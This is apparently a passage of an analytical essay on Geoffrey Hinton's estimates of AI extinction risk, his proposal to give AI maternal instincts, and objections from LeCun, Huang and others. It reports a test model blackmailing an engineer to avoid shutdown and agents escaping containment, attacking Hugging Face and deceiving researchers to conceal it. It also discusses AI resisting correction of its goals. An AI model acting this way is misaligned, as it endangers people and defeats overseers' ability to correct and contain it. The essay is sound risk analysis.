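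|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Valuetainment's report | 10% | Extinction, if AI is unregulated | 30 years |
| June 2024 | METR session | Above 50% as his own view, 10–20% allowing for other people's | Existential threat | None |
| December 2024 | BBC *Today* | 10–20% | AI apocalypse | 30 years in press reports |
| April 2025 | CBS | 10–20% | AI takes over | None |
| June 2025 | Podcast | 10–20% | AI wipes people out | None |
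| 9 July 2025 | Interview with Thompson | About 20% | AI "devours all of us" | 20 years |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills everyone | 10 years |
| 13 October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | "The coming decades" |
| 20 November 2026 | Channel 4 News | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None |

### How an unchanged percentage can hide a change

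Converting Hinton's figures to annual risks makes the different periods comparable. For a total risk *P* over *n* years,

annual risk = 1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

If the risk is 10 percent over ten years, the chance of surviving the whole period is 0.90. The tenth root of 0.90 is 0.9895, so the annual risk is 1.05 percent.

| Total risk | Over 30 years | Over 20 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
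| 10% | 0.35% a year | 0.53% | 1.05% |
| 20% | 0.74% a year | 1.11% | 2.21% |

On this measure, the 10 percent that Hinton called "not unreasonable" on *Newsnight* is three times as high as his 10 percent of early 2024. It is also nearly the same as the 20 percent in 20 years that he accepted from Thompson (1.05 percent a year against 1.11), although the stated figure fell by half. Over 30 years, these rates would add up to 27 and 28 percent, well above the top of the range he gave in December 2024.

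The risk is unlikely to be constant, however. Suppose it is zero until superintelligence arrives and 2 percent a year afterwards. If superintelligence arrives in 25 years, people face the risk for five of the next 30 years, and the total is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 percent. If it arrives in five years, they face the risk for five of the next ten, and the total is the same. A person who came to expect superintelligence 20 years sooner could therefore go from "10 percent within 30 years" to "10 percent within ten" without thinking the machines any more dangerous. The outlook would still be worse, because the total over the full 30 years would rise to about 40 percent.

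The second calculation fits Hinton's statements better than the first does. He has repeatedly told interviewers that he expects smarter machines sooner, but has not said that he expects them to be more hostile.

Hinton's wording is too imprecise for much more arithmetic than this. Both shorter periods came from other people, Thompson's from a half-remembered figure and Derbyshire's from Hubinger. If "the coming decades" in the Guardian account means 30 years, 10 to 20 percent works out at 0.35 to 0.74 percent a year, so Hinton would have become less worried between 9 September and 13 October. Nothing else he said that autumn suggests that he did. He seems to keep a range in mind and accept any reasonable period the question includes. The best evidence that he became more pessimistic is his direct statement that the window had narrowed, and that statement is about time, most likely about when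 the machines will come.

### "They will be the mothers"

Until 2025 Hinton mostly said that he knew of no solution. His one example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, which he often mentioned to show how rare such control is. In August 2025 he proposed that developers build superintelligent AI to care about people as a mother cares about her infant. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as quoted by Fortune (2025). He admitted at T-EDGE that he had held this view for only a few months.

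Hinton's plan assumes that people will not be able to control a much smarter system by giving it orders or locking it up, because it could find ways around them. But they can still influence what it wants while they are building it. Babies survive because their mothers want to look after them. A mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for looking after it, and above all she really cares what happens to it. Hinton told TMTPost that a great deal of evolution went into this, and he wants developers to do something equivalent. The system's care would have to be unconditional, as a mother wants the best for her child whether or not the child is clever.

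Hinton argues that an AI able to rewrite its own code would not delete its maternal instinct. Most mothers, he says, would refuse to switch off their maternal feelings, even though life would be easier without them, because they know the child would suffer. As in his argument about subgoals, a system that has a goal has a reason to resist losing it, because it would then be less likely to achieve it. Hinton usually uses this reasoning to explain why a bad goal would be hard to remove, but it would also protect a good one.

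Some AI mothers might still go wrong. Hinton thinks that people would be no match for a rogue one and that only other AI mothers could restrain it. In the July 2025 interview he called for international research institutes devoted to making AI benevolent. He expects even rival governments to cooperate on this, because none of them wants AI to replace people. On *Newsnight* his only doubt was whether they would do it in time.

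The proposal does not explain how to produce the care, which is the hardest part. Evolution shaped mothers over a great many generations through the survival or death of their offspring. A neural network has no offspring or hormones. Its developers can reward it for answers that look caring, but it may then learn only to look caring, much as chatbots learned to agree with their users. Hinton has named a research goal but has not described a training method or a test that would distinguish real concern from imitation.

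It is also unclear whose mother the AI would be. Human mothers favour their own children over other people's, and an AI built on that model by one country could endanger the rest. If it had to care for everyone, it would be responsible for about eight billion people who disagree about religion, land and money. A good mother also often overrules her child. Hinton's argument that an AI would protect its maternal instinct from change applies equally to a flawed version of that instinct. An AI that had mistakenly learned to want people to be calm, rather than to be well, would resist correction as strongly as one that had learned what its makers intended.

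Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and an old friend of Hinton's, objected publicly in August 2025. She thought he had framed the problem wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Hinton expected similar resistance from the heads of large technology companies, who assume that people must always stay in charge. He would probably answer Li that people will not have this kind of agency once machines are smarter than they are, so they should ask what sort of superior they want. Whether that answer is realistic or defeatist depends on whether he is right that control will fail. Bengio does not accept that control must fail, and is trying to build very capable AI with no goals of its own.

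Hinton's plan also makes his estimates harder to interpret. In April 2025 he warned of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would "take over". By August he was recommending a future in which AI is in charge and treats people kindly. People in that future would permanently depend on AI, as babies depend on their parents. Anyone who counts a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future as an existential catastrophe would have to count the success of his plan as one. Hinton evidently doesn't see it that way, so his figure is best read as the chance of a takeover by AI that doesn't care about people.

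In a September 2026 interview with the Atlantic, reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton said that a very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its task made that essential. But he said that something so much smarter than people would often take control anyway, "because that's the way to get stuff done".

The care would go only from AI to humans. In the October interview with the Guardian, Hinton addressed whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, a question that Anthropic had discussed with philosophers. He said that anyone who talks of duties to these "aliens" will lose their audience. According to 凤凰网, he preferred to be selfish and side with humans.

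### From theory to incidents

In 2023 Hinton said of AI escaping control that "at present it's all just theorizing". By July 2025 he had an example. When Thompson asked what worried him most about existing models, he described one "deciding to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off". He said that nobody had trained it to do that, and that it had absorbed a lot of text from the internet and worked out that blackmail was a good way to stay switched on.

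He was almost certainly referring to tests by Anthropic, but he did not mention that the company, the engineer and the threat were all fictional. He also conflated two explanations that lead to different remedies. If the model reasoned that it could not finish its work once it was off, its behaviour supports his theory of subgoals, and a more capable model should behave this way more readily. If it copied what characters in stories do when someone threatens them, better training data might help. Bengio has distinguished between these explanations more carefully.

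On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI revealed that its models had carried out the attack after escaping from internal testing, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Ma reports that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, and that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed more hacks, some of which its agents had committed after the company added extra safeguards.

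Hinton cited the attack in several interviews that autumn. He told the Atlantic that the agents had been ordered to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to cooperate and then conspired to deceive the researchers and hide what they had done. He told the Guardian that the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had recently sounded like science fiction, but that "it's all happened."

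The attack is much better evidence for the early steps of his argument than anything he had in 2023. The agents had a task, found means that their developers had not intended, and concealed them, which is how he had said subgoals would work. But they were still pursuing the kind of task that people had set them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they wanted power for other purposes or wished anyone harm. The attack also provides little evidence about the last step, from agents that a company can discover and stop to a takeover that nobody can reverse. Hinton says that people learn from other accidents, but "if it takes over, you don't get a second chance".

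Hinton's estimate apparently did not rise after the break-in, which can be reasonable. Evidence should raise an estimate of disaster only to the extent that it is more likely in a world headed for disaster than in one that turns out fine. Suppose someone puts the risk at 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range, and thinks break-ins like this have a 95 percent chance of happening in a world headed for disaster. If that person gives them a 90 percent chance in a world that turns out fine, the news should raise the estimate only to about 16 percent. If the person gives them a 30 percent chance in that world, the estimate should rise to about 36 percent. Hinton had been warning of rogue agents for three years, so he had less reason to be surprised than people who called them fantasy. He may also be repeating 10 to 20 percent out of habit, without checking it against the news.

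Hinton did refine his argument. He asked the Atlantic's listeners to imagine an AI with the job of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a "really smart" one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to have a better world to live in. So more intelligence removes the danger of an AI stupidly misreading an order, but a system can still understand what people want without caring about it. Hinton said the main concern of AI systems at present "is to achieve whatever goal you give them" and not human well-being. The maternal instincts he proposes are meant to make them care about people.

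### The letter on containment

On 13 October 2026, the day the Guardian interview ran, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 other scientists in an open letter on what to do about AI models that can hack. The letter responds to what it calls "high-profile security failures" at several organisations (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). The signatories want an international body to set containment standards for such models and record containment failures. They also want the models to be disconnected from the internet by default (Kervin, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*, 2026). The letter calls for companies to make breaches public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026).

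Press accounts differ on how much power the body should have. Constantin writes that it would set standards, while Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) says it would enforce them. Governments could set up an advisory body quickly, but an enforcement body would need power over companies in the United States and China.

The containment letter suits Hinton better than the 2023 call for a pause, which he refused to sign, because companies could follow the letter and still build new models. He told the Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and that independent evaluators should test models, much as drug companies must show regulators that their products are safe. He has also become more open to slowing AI down. When leading laboratories backed calls to slow down in September, he thought this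 was better than nothing but not enough, and Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down fast. After briefing senators on 16 September, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

The record of failures could eventually inform Hinton's percentages, which for now he can base only on his gut. Nobody can count takeovers, but an accurate register would show how often agents escape, how far they get and how long people take to notice, which are some of the quantities missing from his argument. He would have reason to lower his estimate if the rate of escapes fell and to raise it if the rate rose. The register would be less useful if companies reported only the escapes they had caught, because the undetected ones matter most.

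Cutting models off from the internet would address hacking, which the summer's incidents had shown to be a real danger. It would do less about another danger Hinton described on *Newsnight*. He told Derbyshire that advanced AI would not have to act in the physical world because it could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people". A model contained in the letter's sense could still persuade the people who work with it to do things, such as connecting it to the internet.

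## Objections to the figures from LeCun, Huang and others

Some critics, most prominently Yann LeCun, think the risk is far smaller than Hinton and Bengio estimate. Others, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, object that the estimates have no scientific basis. A critic can't easily make both objections, because someone who believes that nobody can estimate the risk has no grounds for calling it tiny.

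### How small LeCun thinks the risk is

In April 2024 LeCun put the risk below 0.01 percent, a thousandth of Hinton's 10 percent, and called it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The asteroid comparison suggests an even lower figure. LeCun had already used it in a public debate in June 2023, where the physicist Max Tegmark put the asteroid risk at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt (2023) in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. That is 10,000 times lower than LeCun's 0.01 percent ceiling.

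In September 2026 Axios quoted LeCun as saying that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his old ceiling of 0.01 percent. Someone who gave nuclear war a 1 percent chance could call a 0.1 percent chance of doom "a lot less likely", and that is ten times the ceiling. He probably didn't mean to raise his estimate. Like Hinton, he seems to have a general sense of the danger that he expresses differently at different times.

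### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines", as Digital Trends reported. He made the same point to Rothman, saying that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence. But Hinton expects AI to seek control only as a subgoal, so LeCun also needs to explain why a system pursuing its task would not seek control.

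His explanation is a design he calls objective-driven AI. The system predicts what each possible plan would lead to, scores the predicted results against objectives that its makers have fixed, and carries out the plan with the best score. Some of those objectives are guardrails, such as not injuring anyone. Suppose a household robot has to fetch a cup of tea, and its makers define the cost of a plan as

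cost = seconds taken + 10,000 × probability of injuring someone.

The direct route takes 30 seconds but has a 5 percent chance of knocking over a child, so its total penalty is 30 + 500 = 530. The longer route takes 60 seconds and has a 0.01 percent chance of injury, so its penalty is 60 + 1 = 61. The robot therefore takes the longer route, and how much its owner wants the tea would not change that.

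When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of what he had been recommending for years. He named empathy and submission to humans as the main guardrails. The two men therefore agree more than one would expect from their risk estimates, since both want to build the right drives into AI before it becomes very capable. LeCun considers this an engineering task that people roughly know how to do, while Hinton considers it an unsolved problem.

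The tea robot illustrates why Hinton might be right. Its guardrail works only if the robot correctly predicts injuries. If it fails to recognise a child under a blanket as a person, it gives the direct route a penalty of only 30 and takes it. "Submission" and "empathy" are much harder to score than a collision. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers this the main reason that he and LeCun disagree. He writes in *Munk AI debate* (2023) that LeCun thinks he knows in outline how to build a subservient human-level AI, but that Byrnes expects the same design to produce systems that pursue their own interests "with callous disregard for humanity".

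Even a design that works protects people only from the systems that use it. LeCun argued in the 2023 debate that people would not build AI that isn't safe, and that good people would have better AI than bad ones. Suppose that 1,000 groups are able to build a superhuman system, and that each has only a 0.1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous one. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. If such technology has an even chance of arriving, a total risk below 0.01 percent requires

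probability that defences fail < 0.0001 ÷ (0.5 × 0.63) ≈ 0.03 percent.

AI used by good people would have to win more than 99.9 percent of the time. LeCun could reply that far fewer groups will have the means, but he favours open-source AI, which would increase their number.

### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Bengio argued on opposite sides of the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, about three weeks before Bengio's 20 percent estimate appeared. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against. (Margaret Mitchell, who criticised Hinton's warnings that spring, is a different person.)

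LeCun and Melanie Mitchell reached the same conclusion for mostly different reasons. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible, although important elements were missing, and thought people would keep it docile. Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. She called the danger ungrounded speculation that distracted from AI's existing harms, and argued that a truly superintelligent system would understand what people really wanted. Hinton later answered that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. Bengio told the audience that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind.

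| | For the resolution | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After, as first shown | 61% | 39% |
| After, final count | 64% | 36% |

LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules because the audience moved three points towards them. But the voting system had broken down, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. If 1,000 people replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about three points either way. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the totals cannot establish that because they show only the net change. They would also have shifted by three points if ten people in every hundred had moved to LeCun's side and seven to Bengio's.

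The resolution also set no threshold for how high the risk had to be. A person who put it at 1 percent could have voted either way, so the large majority for Bengio's side is not evidence that the audience accepted anything like his estimate.

Von Wendt's summary of the debate at first gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10 to 50 percent. A reader who was evidently Bengio corrected this in a comment under the post. The range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands at a workshop of reinforcement learning researchers, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

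### LeCun after the break-ins

LeCun kept his view after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The "zero concerns" in the title referred to the incidents themselves, which he called "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed the companies for "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents.

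He has a point about the engineering. The agents had been told to exploit software flaws, and a better sandbox might have contained them. But nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI later disclosed further hacks its agents committed after it added safeguards. Even if such failures are preventable, people may not prevent them. Bengio's 2023 calculation counted carelessness as one of the routes to catastrophe, so evidence that leading companies build bad sandboxes should, if anything, raise the estimate.

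On 12 October 2026, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that AI improves gradually and separately in many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to rule people. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that, outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. Software is a large exception, because a hacking agent needs to understand it.

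LeCun's jet comparison and Hinton's reply differ on whether developers can keep learning from AI's failures. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, and no crash threatened human survival. If AI improves gradually, its early failures will be small too, and developers can learn from them. The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern so far. Hinton thinks the pattern will end when a system becomes able to take over, since nobody could then correct the mistake. A person's estimate of the risk therefore depends a good deal on whether they expect a series of small failures before the first irreversible one.

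LeCun has commercial interests of his own. In 2023 he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He has since founded AMI Labs, which is pursuing a different kind of AI from today's language models, and by June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for it (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). These interests are a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they do not refute them.

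### Bengio on why colleagues disagree

In his August 2023 essay, Bengio asked how researchers who share so much knowledge and so many values could disagree so strongly about the risk. Part of his answer was that people want to think of their work as good, so they find it painful to consider that it might be greatly destructive, and reassuring arguments become attractive. He had experienced this himself. He also asked people on both sides, including himself, to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

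He added an analogy from machine learning, where two models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different predictions for cases outside it. Suppose a curve is known only at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, where its values are 1, 2 and 3. The formula *y* = *x* fits these points, and so does *y* = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). At *x* = 5, the first formula gives 5 and the second gives 29. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have all seen the same AI systems, but they disagree about one that surpasses people at everything, which none of them has seen.

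Someone who commits to one formula will be far too confident about position 5. Bengio recommends keeping every view consistent with the facts and logic, and averaging over them. He thinks this rules out both announcing certain doom and ridiculing other people's fears as science fiction. But the first formula is simpler, so a careful person would give it more weight, and researchers can disagree about which view of AI is simpler.

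Bengio's psychological explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish who is wrong. A critic could apply it to Bengio himself. A scientist may also enjoy having seen the danger in time, and Bengio now raises money for a laboratory whose purpose depends on the risk being serious. The explanation also leaves out LeCun's technical reasons. If LeCun's guardrails would work, he has good grounds for optimism whatever his motives are.

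### "Not grounded on science"

On his podcast in September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Huang about Hinton's 10 to 20 percent estimate, which Klein described as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," Huang replied, adding that coming from a scientist "doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also said that such predictions do harm because they could scare young people out of going to college. According to 凤凰网, he objected that neither peer-reviewed research nor a sound mathematical model supported the figure, and that Hinton's authority gave a personal hunch too much influence.

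Nvidia sells the processors that companies use to train and run AI, and would lose business if governments slowed the technology down. TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview on AI*, an opinion piece, describes Huang as firmly in favor of rapid development with little or no regulation. Huang, in turn, has suggested that some talk of doom is meant to win business for cybersecurity firms.

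Hinton agrees with Huang on the main point. A month before Huang's interview, Hinton told CNN that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess". But Huang wants people to stop giving such figures, while Hinton thinks a rough figure is still a useful warning.

### The forecast about radiologists

Huang also said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong", and gave the example of radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to 凤凰网, Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace them within five years and had said that medical schools should stop admitting students at once.

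At a Toronto conference in 2016, Hinton actually said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, although it might take ten. He was talking about performance and did not say that radiologists would be gone by 2021. But his advice made sense only if hospitals would soon need far fewer of them, so Huang's version is exaggerated but not unfair. Hinton has admitted that the five-year forecast failed, and hospitals still need radiologists ten years later.

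Huang thinks Hinton confused a task with a job. He told Lex Fridman in an interview that "the purpose of a radiologist is to diagnose disease" and that studying scans is only one part of that job (quoted on StationLM's *#494*). He argues that faster reading of scans let hospitals handle more patients, which increased the demand for doctors.

In 2016 Hinton predicted what would happen to radiologists from what a machine would be able to do, without accounting for hospitals, patients and radiologists' other duties. His argument about extinction has a similar gap between ability and control, and pointing out that gap is a better criticism than calling his warnings "wrong". A system might surpass people at every intellectual task and still need much else to take over, such as factories and people's cooperation.

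Still, Hinton was right about neural networks, and Nvidia owes much of its fortune to their success. He has been good at judging which methods would work, but he has expected some advances too early and others too late. His record is therefore a reason to distrust his dates, but not a clear reason to think his estimate of the danger is too high.

Huang also predicts that AI will create more jobs than it destroys in the long run. If "enough predictions" is meant as an objection to predictions in general, it also applies to his jobs forecast.

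### The bus and the 1 percent headline

Hinton answered Huang in the Guardian on 13 October, saying that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. Constantin reports him as saying that someone who heard that a bus had a 10 percent chance of crashing "wouldn't get on the bus".

Hinton's bus comparison is a good defence of taking precautions. A passenger doesn't need to know whether the risk is 10 percent or 5, because either is far too high for a bus ride. But people accept the risk of an ordinary bus ride, which is well under one in a million. Hinton's answer works only if the danger from AI is much closer to 10 percent than to that ordinary risk, which Huang disputes. A probability is also a kind of prediction, though a single outcome cannot prove it wrong, because even a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing will usually arrive.

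A sick passenger might also have a good reason to board the bus. If the passenger has a 30 percent chance of dying without reaching a hospital, and only this bus goes there, a 10 percent risk of a crash may be worth taking. Hinton expects AI to do a great deal for medicine. But the risk from AI also differs from the bus in a way that supports his side, because it falls on everyone, including people who never agreed to take it.

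Eight days later, El País' *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (2026) quoted him in its headline as saying "I'm not a doomer" and "I think there's a 1% chance it will destroy us". This is the only figure attributed to him since 2024 that is outside his usual range, and it is a tenth of that range's lower end. On *Newsnight* six weeks earlier, he had reportedly called a figure as low as 1 percent silly. The headline gives no period or condition for the estimate, but one may have been cut from so short a quotation, or the wording may have changed in translation. The headline is therefore weak evidence that Hinton had become so much less worried within days. If the quotation is accurate, it strongly supports those who think his numbers are too unstable to use.

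### No data, no theory and no record

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who advises the International AI Safety Report, and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that a probability is credible if it is based on past cases, an accepted theory, or the judgment of forecasters with a good record on similar questions. They wrote that estimates of AI extinction risk have none of these.

To estimate a risk from past cases, a forecaster needs a reference class, which is a set of similar past events. An insurer can draw on millions of drivers, but for AI, different classes give very different answers. A simple rule for estimating a probability from few cases adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. If none of 100 earlier technologies wiped out humanity, the rule gives 1 ÷ 102, or about 1 percent. Hinton prefers to compare AI with meetings between more and less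 intelligent beings. If the more intelligent side ended up in control in nine out of ten such meetings, the same rule gives 10 ÷ 12, or about 83 percent. The data don't show which class AI belongs to. The count of harmless technologies is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count a technology that had wiped out humanity.

Theory doesn't provide a basis for the estimates either. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but no comparable laws describe how companies, governments and superhuman machines will behave. Bengio conceded in August 2023, a month after giving his 20 percent estimate, that researchers have neither mathematical models of these developments nor statistics from past experience with machines more intelligent than humans. He declined to give a new figure in 2026 for the same reason.

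Forecasters could still earn trust by doing well on other rare events, but that takes a very long time. Suppose someone gives each of many independent potential disasters a 1 percent chance. Even if that figure is right, there is a 5 percent chance that none of 300 such disasters happens (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05). So it takes about 300 cases without a disaster to show with reasonable confidence that 1 percent was too high. Predicting elections or AI test scores well is some evidence of good judgment, but those events are more common and have closer precedents than human extinction.

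Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on such estimates and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of them. For example, a rule requiring companies to report break-ins by their AI agents would be worth having even if the risk of extinction were zero.

### What a rough number is still good for

Their advice works well for cheap measures, but not for expensive ones such as a long halt to AI development. A government that refuses a halt because the danger is unproven is acting as though the probability were low, and nobody can examine that estimate unless the government states it.

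Rough numbers also show how large a disagreement is. LeCun and Hinton could both call catastrophe "possible but unlikely", but their figures differ at least a thousandfold. A wide range can show this without false precision. In October 2026, for example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom.

The size of the risk also matters to critics who call the subject a distraction. Byrnes points out that if the chance of extinction in the next 50 years is negligible, people have no reason to think about it, and if it is above 10 percent, they should think about it even at the expense of other serious problems. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, and that talk of it becomes "very, very harmful" when it dominates public debate. His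 complaint is fair if the danger is remote, but silence would do more harm than the talk if it is not, so Jordan also needs an estimate of the risk.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a narrower claim. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI already causes harm and carries many real risks, but calls the constant focus on the end of the world absurd. In his headline, he rejects extinction by 2030, so someone could agree with him on that and still accept Hinton's 10 to 20 percent over several decades.

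If LeCun's arguments about docile machines are sound, they lower the risk and support a small estimate. But the lack of data, theory and a forecasting record counts against small estimates as much as large ones, and perhaps more, because a very low probability is a very confident claim. Under the rule that 100 harmless technologies imply a 1 percent risk, it would take about 10,000 to reach LeCun's 0.01 percent. Similarly, 300 uneventful cases would be enough to test a forecast of 1 percent, but testing one of 0.01 percent would take about 30,000.
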